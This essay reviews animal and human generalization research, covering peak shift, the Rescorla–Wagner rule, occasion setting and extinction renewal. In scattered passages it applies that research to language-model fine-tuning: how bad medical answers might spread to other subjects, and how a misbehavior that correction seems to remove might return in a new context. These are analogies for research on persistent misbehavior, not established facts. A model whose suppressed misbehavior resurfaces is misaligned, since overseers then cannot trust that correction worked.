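Subtraction can only lower a response. In the table, adding an S− lowers the highest response from 50 to 25. But Hanson's pigeons trained with both an S+ and an S− pecked more at their peak than pigeons trained with the S+ alone, so something in the training must also have strengthened the response.

Jenkins and Harrison (1962), in *Generalization Gradients of Inhibition Following Auditory Discrimination Learning*, tried to measure inhibition by itself. They used one or more tones as the S− and either white noise or silence as the S+, so all the test tones were equally far from the S+ and any difference in responding had to come from the S−. The birds responded somewhat less at pitches near the S−, but the gradients were broad and shallow. In a further experiment, the birds learned to distinguish neighboring tones, and their responses became concentrated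 around the S+. Subtracting any plausible gradient of inhibition could not produce that concentration.

*Excitation, Inhibition, and Discrimination Learning in a Free-Operant Avoidance Situation* (Klein, 1973) tested Spence's subtraction account more directly, using twelve pigeons that pressed a treadle to postpone electric shocks. Four birds had a 1,000 Hz tone as the S+ and white noise as the S−, giving an excitation gradient. Another four had white noise as the S+ and a 1,500 Hz tone as the S−, giving an inhibition gradient. Klein combined the two gradients to predict the behavior of the last four birds, whose S+ was the 1,000 Hz tone and whose S− was the 1,500 Hz tone. The prediction had the right shape, but the birds' responses shifted further from the S− than predicted. With four birds per group, the evidence is modest, but it is consistent with Jenkins and Harrison's view that subtraction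 is only part of the explanation.

Terrace argued that peak shift occurs because the S− becomes unpleasant and animals move away from it. In support of this idea, pigeons don't show peak shift after errorless training, in which the S− is so faint at first that they never respond to it and never have the frustration of an unrewarded peck. Lyons, Klipec and Steinsultz also found no peak shift in animals trained under a tranquilizer, although those animals did respond to the S−. But in Klein's experiment the S− signaled a rest from shocks, which ought to have been pleasant, and the pigeons' responses still shifted away from it, so an unpleasant S− can't be necessary for peak shift.

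Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed work on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and concluded that such biases follow the same patterns almost everywhere. The response curve usually has a peak, but if the stimuli differ in intensity, as when a sound gets louder, responding often keeps rising past the trained value.

### When people find a rule

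People's responses often keep rising too. In most of the human experiments that Livesey and McLaren review, participants learned to sort two stimuli into two categories and were then most accurate with the most extreme examples, not with ones just beyond the training pair. Intensity alone might explain the results for brightness and lifted weight, but other experiments found the same pattern with location, pitch or the angle of a line, where animals normally show a peak. Participants most likely worked out a rule, such as "press left for the higher one," which is easiest to apply at the extremes.

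If finding a rule suppresses peak shift, the shift should return when the rule is hard to find. Jones and McLaren taught people to sort two greens that differed in brightness. With normal training, people could state the rule and did best on the most extreme brightnesses. When the experimenters halved the number of training trials or made the correct answer less predictable, most people could not state the rule and did best on brightnesses only slightly beyond the trained ones. The stimuli were the same throughout, so their intensity cannot explain the difference.

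The same idea can explain the early peak that disappeared during Livesey and McLaren's color test. They made the rule hard to find by using two very similar greens and putting an unrelated pattern task between them, so that the 32 participants could not easily compare the colors. In the last quarter of training, participants were right only 66.9% of the time. Over the test as a whole, accuracy was highest three steps beyond the trained colors. A second experiment linked the early peak to being unable to describe the difference between the colors. Participants probably discovered the difference by seeing the test's much wider range of hues, from greenish yellow to greenish blue.

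People who follow a rule can extend a response much further than the similarity of the stimuli would suggest. A contrast that keeps a pigeon's response close to the S+ can lead a person to respond more strongly to stimuli far beyond it. Whether a contrast confines a response depends on how the learner interprets the difference between the S+ and the S−.

### Which contrasts matter

An animal trained with an S− that lacks the trained stimulus, like Jenkins and Harrison's silence, learns that the stimulus matters. If the S− instead differs from the trained stimulus on one dimension, the animal learns that the value on that dimension matters, so its response narrows more. Practice with one kind of difference doesn't necessarily help with another. In an experiment by Marsh, practice with easily distinguished colors helped animals with a harder color problem, but practice with brightness did not.

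Non-reward provides a contrast only when it occurs with a different stimulus from the one present during reward. On a variable-interval schedule, many of a pigeon's pecks earn nothing, but the same S+ is present for these pecks as for those that earn food. According to *Attention & Categorization*, schedules with longer waits between rewards tend to produce shallower gradients, whereas they should produce steeper ones if unrewarded pecks were enough to narrow the response.

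How close the S− should be is less clear. The pigeons that learned to tell 1,000 Hz from 950 Hz had the narrowest gradient in their experiment. But in *Discrimination training affects stimulus generalization in mice during Pavlovian eyeblink conditioning*, the gradient below the reinforced tone was steeper when the unreinforced tone was further away. The unreinforced tone was always lower than the reinforced one, by 0.15 to 1.32 octaves, and at every distance it reduced blinking to tones below the reinforced one.

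Miller (2013), in *Exploring Strategies for Melanoma Detection Utilizing Discrimination Training*, found something similar in people who learned to pick out pictures of moles. Their gradients shifted when the S− was quite distinct from the S+ but not when it was more similar, the reverse of Hanson's result. This may be because a contrast has no effect until the learner has mastered it, and close contrasts take longer to master. Klein's pigeons needed an average of 29 sessions to distinguish two tones, compared with fewer than 11 to distinguish a tone from noise. Hanson's pigeons had plenty of training, whereas people in a short experiment may never master a fine distinction.

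Which side of the S+ the S− is on also matters. Two S− stimuli from the same end of Miller's range of moles had a fairly weak effect, but one from each end produced highly consistent responses. A single S− doesn't teach a learner to withhold the response on the other side of the S+, and peak shift can even increase responding there.

It is also uncertain how far inhibition spreads. *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants* reports that ants generalized less from an unrewarded odor than from a rewarded one, while Jenkins and Harrison found broad gradients of inhibition in pigeons. The difference in species or the pigeons' task may explain the disagreement. The pigeons only had to distinguish tones from noise or silence, so they didn't need to learn which pitch went unrewarded. If inhibition is narrow, an S− will suppress the response only to similar stimuli.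 Good answers mixed into a model's fine-tuning data as an S− might then suppress the trained behavior only on the subjects they cover.

### Narrowing without an S−

More training with the S+ alone can narrow a response. Hearst and Koresko trained four groups of pigeons to peck a disk with a vertical line on it, for two, four, seven or fourteen sessions of fifty minutes each. They tested the birds with lines at nine angles. Birds trained for two sessions pecked about 50% more at the vertical line than at a horizontal one, while those trained for fourteen pecked more than three times as much at the vertical line.

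In the model that Yu and colleagues fitted to people's expectations of shock, a stronger link between stimulus and outcome multiplies the response to every stimulus by the same amount. A stronger link between the line and food should therefore have left the ratio of responses to vertical and horizontal at about 1.5, so the birds must also have become more sensitive to the angle. The rest of the disk and the box would mainly have taught the birds to peck where there was a line, whatever its angle, even if those surroundings acted as an implicit S−, as a defender of Lashley and Wade could argue.

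Animals can also learn about differences between stimuli without reward. Gibson, Walk and Tighe hung triangles and circles in rats' cages for 90 days. When later trained to respond to one shape and not the other, these rats learned faster than rats that had never seen the shapes.

Many similar examples can also narrow a response by themselves, as with the poisonous berries found close together. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths stated the general rule, which they call the size principle, in a 2001 extension of Shepard's theory. If someone draws n examples at random from a category h with |h| members, the probability of any particular series is (1/|h|)ⁿ. A series that includes anything outside the category has a probability of zero. The rule therefore favors the smallest category that contains all the examples, and favors it more strongly with each new example.

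Suppose you hear an unfamiliar word and think it means either "dog" or "Dalmatian." There are 100 pictures of dogs, ten of which show Dalmatians. Before seeing any examples, you are 90% sure that the word means "dog." Someone then draws pictures at random from those that the word describes, putting each one back. Every picture drawn shows a Dalmatian.

| Dalmatians seen | How many times more probable the pictures are if the word means "Dalmatian" | Probability that it means "dog" |
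|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90% |
| 1 | 10 | 47% |
| 2 | 100 | 8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

After hearing a word used for one Dalmatian, you would put the chance that it also applies to a poodle at 47%. After hearing it used for three Dalmatians, you would put the chance below 1%, even though nobody has told you that the word doesn't apply to poodles. If the word meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians.

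People do reason this way. Fei Xu and Tenenbaum reported in 2007 that adults and young children extended a new word less widely after three similar examples, such as three Dalmatians, than after one. In 2011, John Spencer and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when people saw the examples one after another instead of together, which suggested that it came from comparing them. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank then ran twelve experiments with 600 participants and reproduced both results. They concluded that the effect doesn't depend on seeing the examples together, and that the order of the trials had caused the discrepancy.

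The evidence from animals is more mixed. In *Colour generalization by domestic chicks*, Baddeley, Osorio and Jones trained chicks with one or two colors and tested them with others. As Tenenbaum and Griffiths's theory predicts, the chicks did not extend their response beyond the training colors on the line from red to yellow. They preferred an intermediate color to the trained ones, which the theory could accommodate once the researchers allowed for the chicks' uncertainty about what they had seen. But chicks trained with two complementary colors did not generalize to the gray in between, which they should have done if they had assumed a single region covering both.

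The size principle also depends on how the learner thinks the examples were chosen. If you pick out three Dalmatians yourself and ask whether the word applies to each, they are all Dalmatians because you chose them. The answer would be "yes" each time whether the word meant "dog" or "Dalmatian," so the examples don't favor either meaning. Xu and Tenenbaum also found that people narrowed the meaning when a teacher chose the examples but not when they chose the examples themselves.

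The usual way of fine-tuning a language model resembles the second case. The loss generally measures how well the model predicts the answers, not the questions. A model that gives bad answers on every subject can therefore have exactly the same loss on medical questions as one that gives bad answers only on medicine, however many questions there are. A person would suspect a narrow rule because every question is about medicine, but the loss doesn't take that into account. A model might still learn the narrower behavior for other reasons, but the size principle gives no grounds for expecting more examples on one subject to confine the behavior to that subject.

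## How error-driven learning divides control among cues

A rat that gets food whenever a tone and a light come on together could connect the food with the tone, the light or both. The training doesn't determine which. Similarly, a model trained on bad medical answers could learn to give bad answers only about medicine or about everything. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts how strongly such a learner will connect the outcome with each cue. It is precise enough for us to calculate how far a response should spread to a new context, and how much contrast training or later correction should change that.

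### One error shared by all the cues

Leon Kamin's experiments on blocking helped undermine the view, common until the late 1960s, that pairing a cue with an outcome was enough to connect the two. Kamin first taught rats that a sound signaled a shock, then added a light to the sound and gave the same shock. These rats learned very little about the light, while rats that had skipped the first stage learned much more. But if Kamin made the shock stronger when he added the light, the light did gain control over the rats' behavior. According to *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996), Kamin's intuition was that animals learn about an event only to the extent that it surprises them.

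Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner captured this idea in the equation introduced earlier, which they first presented at a conference in 1969:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

The two learning rates are α, the cue's salience (how noticeable it is), and β, which depends on the outcome. λ is zero if no outcome follows. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains that the critical change from earlier equations was the use of ΣV, the total strength of all the cues present. Rescorla and Wagner calculated one prediction error per trial and applied it to every cue present, whereas earlier equations used a separate error for each cue.

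Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published the same rule in 1960 as a way to train simple electronic networks, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out the match in 1981. Engineers call it the delta or least-mean-squares rule. As shown earlier, gradient descent produces it in a linear network, one that adds up its weighted inputs. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* notes that such a learner settles near the least-squares solution that linear regression would give. The delta rule normally has one learning rate, whereas Rescorla and Wagner allowed different rates for different cues and for trials with and without the outcome. Dawson (2008) showed that the Rescorla–Wagner model and a perceptron, a simple one-layer network, can make different predictions about some conditioning experiments despite their formal equivalence.

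The shared error explains blocking. Let λ be 1 and αβ be 0.2. After ten trials with the sound alone, the sound's strength is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89, and only 0.11 of the error is left to teach the rat about the light. The light will therefore gain 11% of what it would have gained without the first stage, however many trials follow. (Qiao derives the same formula for the fast memory of linear attention.)

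Error-driven learning also explains overshadowing, which Pavlov had described. When two new cues appear together, the more salient one gains strength faster and removes most of the prediction error. With saliences of 0.4 for a light and 0.1 for a tone, the light ends with a strength of 0.8 and the tone with 0.2, although both came with the outcome on every trial.

Less obviously, error-driven learning also predicts that rewarding an animal can weaken its response. Suppose two cues each reach a strength of 1 in separate training and are then presented together with the usual reward. Their total is 2 but the reward supports only 1, so the error is −1 and each cue should fall to 0.5. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla found such a drop, which psychologists call overexpectation.

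### Relative validity

In 1968, Wagner and three colleagues trained rats with two compounds, AX and BX, each made of sounds and lights. For one group, the outcome always followed AX and never followed BX. For the other, it followed each compound half the time. The outcome followed X on half its trials in both groups, but X controlled behavior much less in the first group, where A predicted the outcome better than X did. Psychologists call this the relative-validity effect. *Effect of Relative Stimulus Validity* reports the same result in rats whose fear was measured by how much it reduced their licking.

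In the terms used for Pavlov's circle and square, X is a shared feature and A is a distinctive one. We can calculate X's strength exactly if all saliences are equal and all strengths start at zero. Each AX trial changes A and X by the same amount, and each BX trial changes B and X by the same amount, so X always equals A + B. In the first group, learning stops when A + X = 1 and B + X = 0. Substituting A = 1 − X and B = −X gives X = 1 − 2X, so X is 1/3, A is 2/3 and B is −1/3. B's negative strength cancels the response X would otherwise produce on BX trials.

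In the second group, if learning is equally fast on trials with and without the outcome, each compound settles around 1/2 and X again at 1/3. The rule therefore gives Wagner's result only if learning is faster on trials with the outcome. If it is twice as fast, the compounds settle around 2/3 and X around 4/9. Jones and Pearce (2014), in *The fate of redundant cues*, cite experiments by Rescorla in which rewarded trials had the larger effect on rats.

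Their own experiments are harder for the Rescorla–Wagner rule to explain. They gave rats sugar solution after A, AX and BY, but not after CY. The rule predicts that X should end with no strength, because A blocks it, and that Y should end with about 1/3 of the maximum. But the rats responded more to X than to Y across two tests combined, although the second test alone showed no difference. In a further experiment with 48 rats, a blocked cue again produced more responding than a cue shared by rewarded and unrewarded compounds, and the relative-validity effect also appeared. No choice of learning rates lets the rule produce both results.

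Either blocking is less complete than the rule predicts, or contrast training weakens a shared feature more than the rule predicts. Jones and Pearce suggest that attention is part of the explanation. They cite work in which animals were trained with AX rewarded and BX unrewarded, and then learned new things about X less readily than about A. The rule treats salience as fixed, so it leaves this effect out and may underestimate how well contrast training keeps a response from spreading.

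### One training context and many others

Wagner's design had a single contrast, but the same arithmetic shows what happens with several and whether it matters when they occur. Suppose training produces a response in a context made up of cue A, which occurs only there, and cue X, which occurs in every context. All cues are equally salient and start with zero strength.

If the learner sees only AX, the strengths of A and X grow equally until they add up to 1, so each ends at 1/2. A new context contains X and a feature the learner has never seen, so the response there is 1/2.

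Training can also include n contrasting contexts, each with its own distinctive feature and a target response of zero. X again equals the sum of the values of all the distinctive features. At the end of training, A is 1 − X and each of the other n features is −X, so X = 1 − X − nX, which gives X = 1/(n + 2). This is also the response to a new context. In the training context, the response stays at 1 because A rises by as much as X falls.

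If the n contexts come only after training on AX has finished, A is absent from all of those trials and keeps its strength of 1/2. X starts at 1/2 and changes by the sum of the new distinctive features' strengths, each of which ends at −X. So X − 1/2 = −nX, which gives X = 1/(2(n + 1)). The response in the training context is now 1/2 + 1/(2(n + 1)).

| Contrasting contexts | New context, contrasts mixed in | Training context, contrasts mixed in | New context, contrasts afterwards | Training context, contrasts afterwards |
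|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

With one contrast, more repetition can't bring the response in a new context below 1/3. Once the contrasting context's own feature reaches −1/3, it cancels X there, so the error is zero and learning stops. A second contrasting context lacks that feature, so it produces a response at first, and correcting that response weakens X further. Each additional contrasting context weakens X again. Limiting the spread further therefore requires different contrasting contexts rather than more examples from the first.

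No amount of contrasting training in other contexts lowers the response in the original training context if training there continues. If a language model learned this way, a developer who mixed bad medical answers with good answers on eight other subjects would get a model that behaved fairly well on a ninth subject but as badly on medicine as it would have without the good answers.

Later correction on other subjects lowers the response to AX by weakening X, but however many subjects it covers, the response can't fall below 1/2, because A keeps its share. After eight corrections, the learner responds at zero in each corrected context and at 0.06 in a new one, so the behavior seems to be gone, but the learner still responds at 0.56 in the training context. Correction has to include A to remove A's share. If it takes place in the training context, A and X fall to zero together, and the learner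 should not respond in any context. Psychologists can check this prediction with AAB renewal, in which training and extinction share one context and the test uses another.

### How much depends on salience

Assuming equal saliences simplifies the calculation. If X is s times as salient as every other feature, its strength changes s times as much on each trial, and the same reasoning gives X = s/(1 + s(n + 1)) when the contrasts are mixed in. In a linear network, a feature's salience is the square of its size as an input, because the size affects both how fast the weight changes and how much it contributes to the output. Doubling the size therefore quadruples the salience.

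| Salience of X relative to the other features | New context, no contrasts | New context, eight contrasts mixed in | Training context, eight contrasts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Without contrasts in training, the response to a new context depends almost entirely on the cues' relative salience. It can range from near zero to near full strength, and any response in that range fits the training data perfectly. With eight contrasts mixed in, even a sixteenfold difference in salience has little effect on the response.

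Salience also affects how well late correction works. If the training context is highly salient, it gains most of the control over the response, so the response spreads little and survives correction in other contexts almost intact. If the shared feature is more salient, the response spreads widely, but correction in other contexts removes most of it. A behavior that barely appears outside its training context may therefore be harder to remove by correcting it elsewhere.

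Experimenters can adjust the salience of a tone or light by changing its loudness or brightness. Nobody can determine the salience of "this is a medical question" from a prompt, because it depends on how earlier training taught the model to represent the text. The table shows which direction a change should go, but predicting how far a particular model's misbehavior will spread requires knowing the saliences.

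### When adding up the cues is not enough

So far, each response has been a sum of separate contributions. Some tasks have no solution of this form. In negative patterning, a tone brings food and a light brings food, but the two together bring nothing. The tone and the light would each need a strength of 1, and their sum would need to be 0. With equal numbers of each kind of trial and equal learning rates, a linear learner does best by giving each cue a strength of 1/3. It then responds to the pair at 2/3, twice as strongly as to either cue alone, when it should not respond to the pair at all. Animals find negative patterning hard, but they can learn it.

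One solution, used in Mondragón and colleagues' model, is to treat the combination as a separate cue. This configural cue is present only when the tone and light occur together, and it gains or loses strength like any other cue. If the tone and light each have a strength of 1 and the configural cue has a strength of −2, the learner responds correctly on all three kinds of trial.

A network can learn to make such a cue if it has hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. Let a be 1 when the tone is on and 0 when it is off, and let b be 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. A hidden unit that computes h = max(0, a + b − 1) is active only when both are on, and the output a + b − 2h is correct for every combination of tone and light.

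Configural cues can also reduce how much a behavior spreads. If the combination of A and X counts as a third cue of equal salience, training on AX splits the strength three ways, so the response in a new context is 1/3 of its trained strength instead of 1/2.

John Pearce went further in a theory first published in 1987, in which an animal connects the outcome with the whole pattern of stimuli present. The response then spreads to other patterns according to their similarity to the trained one. The similarity of two patterns is the share of the first that also occurs in the second, multiplied by the share of the second that also occurs in the first. AX and a new context containing X have half their features in common, so their similarity is ½ × ½, or 1/4. Training on AX alone therefore gives a response of 1/4 in the new context.

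Mixing in n contrasts lowers this to 1/(n + 4), so variety still helps. Later correction in other contexts reduces the response in the training context even less than under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The strength that belongs to AX as a whole changes only when AX itself appears, and the other patterns can only offset it through their similarity to AX. The response in the training context stays above 3/4 however many other contexts the correction covers.

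Pearce's theory solves negative patterning easily, because the tone and light together form a pattern with its own strength. But according to Jones and Pearce, simulations of the theory can't account for both the relative-validity effect and the unexpectedly strong response to a blocked cue, a failure it shares with the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

### Cues that act as gates

A cue can also affect behavior without producing a response of its own. Peter Holland proposed in 1983 that an animal may learn to use one cue as a sign of whether the outcome will follow another cue. The first cue, called an occasion setter, works like a gate on the connection between the second cue and the outcome.

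To tell whether one cue controls the response to another or simply adds to it, one has to know which cue is producing the response. Fraser and Holland (2019), in *Occasion Setting*, describe how Robert Ross and Holland did this in 1981. Rats that expect food after a light rear up on their hind legs and then wait quietly at the food cup. Rats that expect it after a sound startle and make short, rapid head jerks. Ross and Holland gave rats food after a light and tone presented together, but not after the tone alone. The rats responded to the pair by rearing and waiting at the cup, as they would for a light, so only the light had become associated with food, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts.

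When the light came on before the tone, the rats reared at the light and then jerked their heads at the tone. They didn't jerk their heads when the tone came without the light. The head jerks therefore came from a connection between tone and food that the light had activated.

Holland later presented the light repeatedly without food. Rats trained with the light before the tone stopped rearing at the light, but it still enabled their response to the tone. In rats trained with both cues at once, the same treatment greatly weakened the response to the pair. Presenting a gating cue alone is therefore a poor way to remove its control over behavior, although a few experiments with other procedures have not found that this control persists.

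An occasion setter is usually specific to the response it was trained with. In Holland's laboratory, an occasion setter had no effect on a cue that rats had learned about separately, but when rats learned two occasion-setting tasks, each occasion setter also affected the other's target cue. Bonardi, Bartle and Jennings (2012), in *US specificity of occasion setting*, found somewhat wider transfer. They trained rats with two occasion setters, one for sugar solution and one for oil, and then combined them with sounds that had each separately signaled one of these foods. The rats responded more when the occasion setter and the sound had been paired with the same food.

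Rats learned these tasks more slowly when both cues came from the same sense, and a silent gap between the cues made gating stronger. Fraser and Holland present both results as difficult for a simple configural account, which a supporter of Pearce could use to argue that the rats had merely learned light-then-tone as a single pattern. Stimuli ought to fuse into a pattern most easily when they are alike and close together in time. In pigeons, however, the effect of a gap has been mixed.

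Gates also form without a gap if the second cue is much more intense than the first. They tend to form when the second cue connects quickly with the outcome, because it is close in time or hard to miss, but the first cue better predicts whether the outcome will come. A context is often like the first cue, since it is in the background throughout and a tone or light stands out against it. Contexts often act as occasion setters in experiments, but some act as ordinary cues.

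People may form gates even more readily. *Occasion setting in humans* discusses experiments in which a cue leads to an outcome by itself but not when a second cue is added. Most participants learned to treat the second cue as something like an occasion setter. According to the commentary, one advantage of learning this way is that people can record an exception without changing the connection they already learned.

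### Features that signal reward are easier to learn about

Around 1970, Herbert Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury found that pigeons learn to tell a rewarded display from an unrewarded one more readily when the distinguishing feature is on the rewarded display, which is known as the feature-positive effect. Their two displays differed only in one small mark. When the mark was on the rewarded display, the birds learned to peck at it and stopped pecking at the display without it. When the mark was on the unrewarded display, most birds kept pecking at both.

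Both versions of the task have an additive solution. In the easy one, the mark needs a strength of 1 and the rest of the display needs 0. In the hard one, the rest of the display needs 1 and the mark needs −1. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts slower learning in the hard version, because the strengths have to change more in total and the mark's strength can become negative only after the display's has become positive, but it doesn't predict that most birds will fail. Still, the effect suggests that a response is easier to tie to the presence of a cue than to its absence.

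### What a gate costs

Learning to respond in only one context takes longer than learning to respond in all of them. In the example with A and X, a learner may have to respond only in AX or in all n + 1 contexts. Every trial changes the strength of X, which all the contexts share, while the strength of each distinctive feature changes only when its own context appears. If the steps are small, the error common to all the contexts shrinks n + 2 times as fast as the differences between them, which is three times as fast with one contrast and ten times with eight.

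As a result, a response that training eventually confines first spreads and then recedes. With one contrast, the response to the unrewarded context rises to about 0.19 before it falls to zero. Pavlov's dogs went through a similar period of generalization. Stopping training early would therefore leave the response more widely spread than continuing it would.

Learning is much harder when adding up the cues can't predict the reward. Peterson, Maheras and colleagues (2024), in *Sex differences in discrimination behavior and orbitofrontal engagement during context-gated reward prediction*, gave 62 rats a task in which one sound, X, brought food only when the chamber lights were flashing, and another, Y, brought food only in the dark. The two rewarded combinations together contain light, dark, X and Y once each, and so do the two unrewarded ones. If each reward counts as 1, the same four cue strengths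 would have to total 2 for the rewarded combinations and 0 for the unrewarded ones, which is impossible.

Only 40 of the 62 rats learned the task within 72 sessions of 80 trials, and those that did took an average of 48 sessions. Other rats had the same task, except that one rewarded combination brought chocolate milk and the other brought banana pellets. Nearly all of these rats learned it, taking about 17 sessions. Adding the cues' predictions can help here, because the lights and X both predict milk, and darkness and Y both predict pellets. Rats that only had to learn that one sound brought food and the other didn't learned even faster.

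In some rats, the context's control over responding was also unreliable. Among the rats that had learned the task with one food, males were more likely to respond to a sound in the wrong context if the previous trial had brought a reward. Ninety minutes of restraint, which rats find stressful, also made the males less accurate. Females learned more slowly on average, but neither a recent reward nor stress had a clear effect on their accuracy.

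These rats had to build a gate from a light and two sounds. A learner that already has a feature for the right combination can skip that step and treat the combination as another distinctive cue. Large language models probably have many such features before fine-tuning, since predicting text often depends on combinations of subject, format and speaker. A model could then need far less training to acquire a gate than the rats did, and how readily fine-tuning used the gate would depend on the salience of the existing feature.

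## How extinguished responses return when the setting changes

Psychologists name renewal experiments by the contexts of first training, extinction and test, in that order. In ABA renewal, an animal learns a response in context A, stops responding during extinction in context B, and responds again on returning to A. In ABC renewal, the response returns in a third context. In AAB renewal, training and extinction share a context and the response returns in a different one.

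If all features are equally salient, as the earlier calculations assumed, the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that the response at test will be 0.75 of its trained strength in ABA, 0.25 in ABC and zero in AAB.

### One ABA experiment from training to test

In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) used two sets of chambers. One set had black diagonal stripes, a level floor of metal bars and the smell of a pine cleaner. The other had plain walls, bars at two heights and the smell of lemon. Each kind of chamber served as context A for half the rats and as context B for the rest, so the features of one particular chamber could not explain the result.

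The 32 hungry rats first learned to take food pellets from a cup in both contexts. Then, for five days, they spent half an hour a day in context A, where pressing a lever earned pellets on a variable-interval schedule averaging 30 seconds. Over the next four days, pressing the lever earned nothing. Half the rats had these extinction sessions in context B (the ABA group) and half in context A (the AAB group). On the last day, every rat spent ten minutes with the lever in each context, about an hour apart, and pressing still earned no food.

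All sixteen rats in the ABA group pressed more in context A than in context B, on average more than ten times as much, partly because they hardly pressed at all in B. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* gives absolute rates for six rats in a similar experiment. Five of them responded 5 to 12 times a minute during training, and most responded less than once a minute by the end of extinction. All six responded more when they returned to the training context, especially in the first session, and then fell back to about one response a minute.

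The revival was short because the rats still got no food, so the test served as more extinction training. A language model's weights stay fixed during tests, so a misbehavior that came back would keep appearing until somebody retrained the model.

### Responses that return in a new context

The AAB group also pressed more outside the extinction context, by 67%, and again all sixteen rats showed the increase. For an ABC test, Bouton, Todd and their coauthors trained another sixteen rats in a third kind of chamber, which smelled of anise, and extinguished their pressing in one of the other two. Fifteen of the sixteen pressed more in the remaining chamber than in the extinction chamber, though the increase was not large. The rats could have learned that a move to an unfamiliar place means no more food, which would have kept them from pressing after a second move. If they did learn this, it did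 not prevent renewal.

ABA renewal was the strongest, as the Rescorla–Wagner calculation predicts, but the rats also showed AAB renewal, which the calculation rules out. The calculation could account for this if eating from the food cup in context B before training had made the rats more likely to press there.

Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, had already dealt with this possibility in experiments on fear. They gave rats a shock after a minute of darkness in context A, then extinguished the fear in the same context. To measure fear, they divided the number of times a rat pressed a lever for food during the darkness by its total presses during the darkness and the minute before it. A score of 0.5 means no fear, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing altogether. The average was 0.15 at the end of conditioning and close to 0.5 by the last extinction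 trial. The darkness then frightened the rats more in context B, where they had never had a shock, than it did in A.

In another experiment, some of the rats also learned to fear a noise in context B and then had that fear extinguished there. For these rats, both contexts had the same history of shocks and omitted shocks, so what either context signaled by itself could not explain a difference between them. Their fear of the darkness still returned in B, about as strongly as in the other rats. The effect also appeared with food in place of shocks. By the end of extinction, average visits to the food cup during a tone that had signaled food had fallen from 10.54 to 0.36. The rats then made more visits during the tone in B than in A.

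Before 2011, three research teams had looked for AAB renewal in rats that pressed levers for food or drugs, and none had found it. Those teams had given more extinction than Bouton, Todd and their coauthors did in their first experiment, which might have explained the failures. But when Bouton, Todd and their coauthors raised the number of extinction sessions from four to twelve, 14 of 16 rats still pressed more in the new context, compared with 13 of 16 after four sessions. A more likely explanation is that the earlier teams compared separate groups of rats, which makes a small effect harder to see than comparing each rat with itself.

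AAB renewal is still the least dependable of the three. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, rats that had learned to expect sugar after a cue showed ABA renewal but no AAB renewal. In the ABC experiment, responding in the third context did not differ significantly from responding in either of the other two. Each experiment had only eleven rats, too few to rule out a small effect. The usual order of strength is ABA, then ABC, then AAB, but the evidence is much better for ABA coming first than for the order of the other two.

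The original training also affects how strongly a response returns. In *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization on the renewal of instrumental behavior*, Todd, Winterbauer and Bouton (2011) found that more training strengthened both ABA and ABC renewal, and that training in several contexts strengthened ABC renewal. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the second result, because features common to all the training contexts gain more control than they would in one. After training in eight contexts and extinction in a ninth, the predicted response in a new context is 0.44, compared with 0.25 after training in a single context. Fine-tuning data that pair a bad habit with many kinds of prompt resemble training in several contexts.

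### Very long extinction

Bouton and Dale Swartzentruber reported in 1989 that fear returned in the original context after 84 extinction trials, although only eight pairings with shock had established it. They had no comparison group with fewer extinction trials. Rauhut and colleagues included such a group in 2001, and Tamai and Nakajima compared three amounts of extinction in *Renewal of Formerly Conditioned Fear in Rats after Extensive Extinction Training* (2000). The table compares these experiments with the one with tripled extinction sessions. A dash means the experiment did not make that comparison.

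| Experiment | First training | Extinction | Return in the original context (ABA) | Return in a new context (AAB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouton and Swartzentruber | 8 pairings with shock | 84 trials | Yes | – |
| Rauhut and colleagues | 12 pairings with shock | 20 or 100 trials | Equally strong after both | – |
| Tamai and Nakajima | 24 pairings with shock | 32, 72 or 112 trials | Equally strong after all three | Yes after 72, no after 112 |
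| Bouton, Todd and colleagues | 6 sessions of lever pressing | 4 or 12 sessions | – | Yes after both |

Tamai and Nakajima's rats had stopped showing fear by the 32nd extinction trial, but eighty more trials did not weaken the fear that returned in the original context. An experimenter who tested the rats only in the extinction context would have seen eighty trials of calm behavior and might have concluded that the fear was permanently gone.

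Those extra extinction trials prevented the fear from returning in a new context when training and extinction had taken place in the same context. Tripling the amount of extinction did not prevent lever pressing from returning. The two studies used different responses and measured extinction in different units, so the lever-pressing rats may just have needed more extinction.

### Other ways an extinguished response returns

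An extinguished response can also return without a change of place. *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction* (Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, 2006) reviews three ways this happens.

Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response after time has passed. In one experiment, rats whose extinction trials came 4 minutes apart responded again after a 16-minute wait, while rats whose trials came 16 minutes apart did not. The wait was new only to the first group. Bouton, Westbrook and their coauthors suggest that the time between trials is part of the context, which would make spontaneous recovery a form of renewal. This can't be the whole explanation, because changing the interval from 16 minutes to 4 did not bring the response back.

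Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished response after the outcome occurs again without the cue, as when a rat gets a shock without the tone that used to precede it. In 1984, Bouton compared two cues that rats feared equally little. Fear of one had been partly extinguished, while the other had only been paired with shock. Making the test context dangerous increased fear of the extinguished cue but had no effect on fear of the other. The rats' behavior before the test had not revealed this difference.

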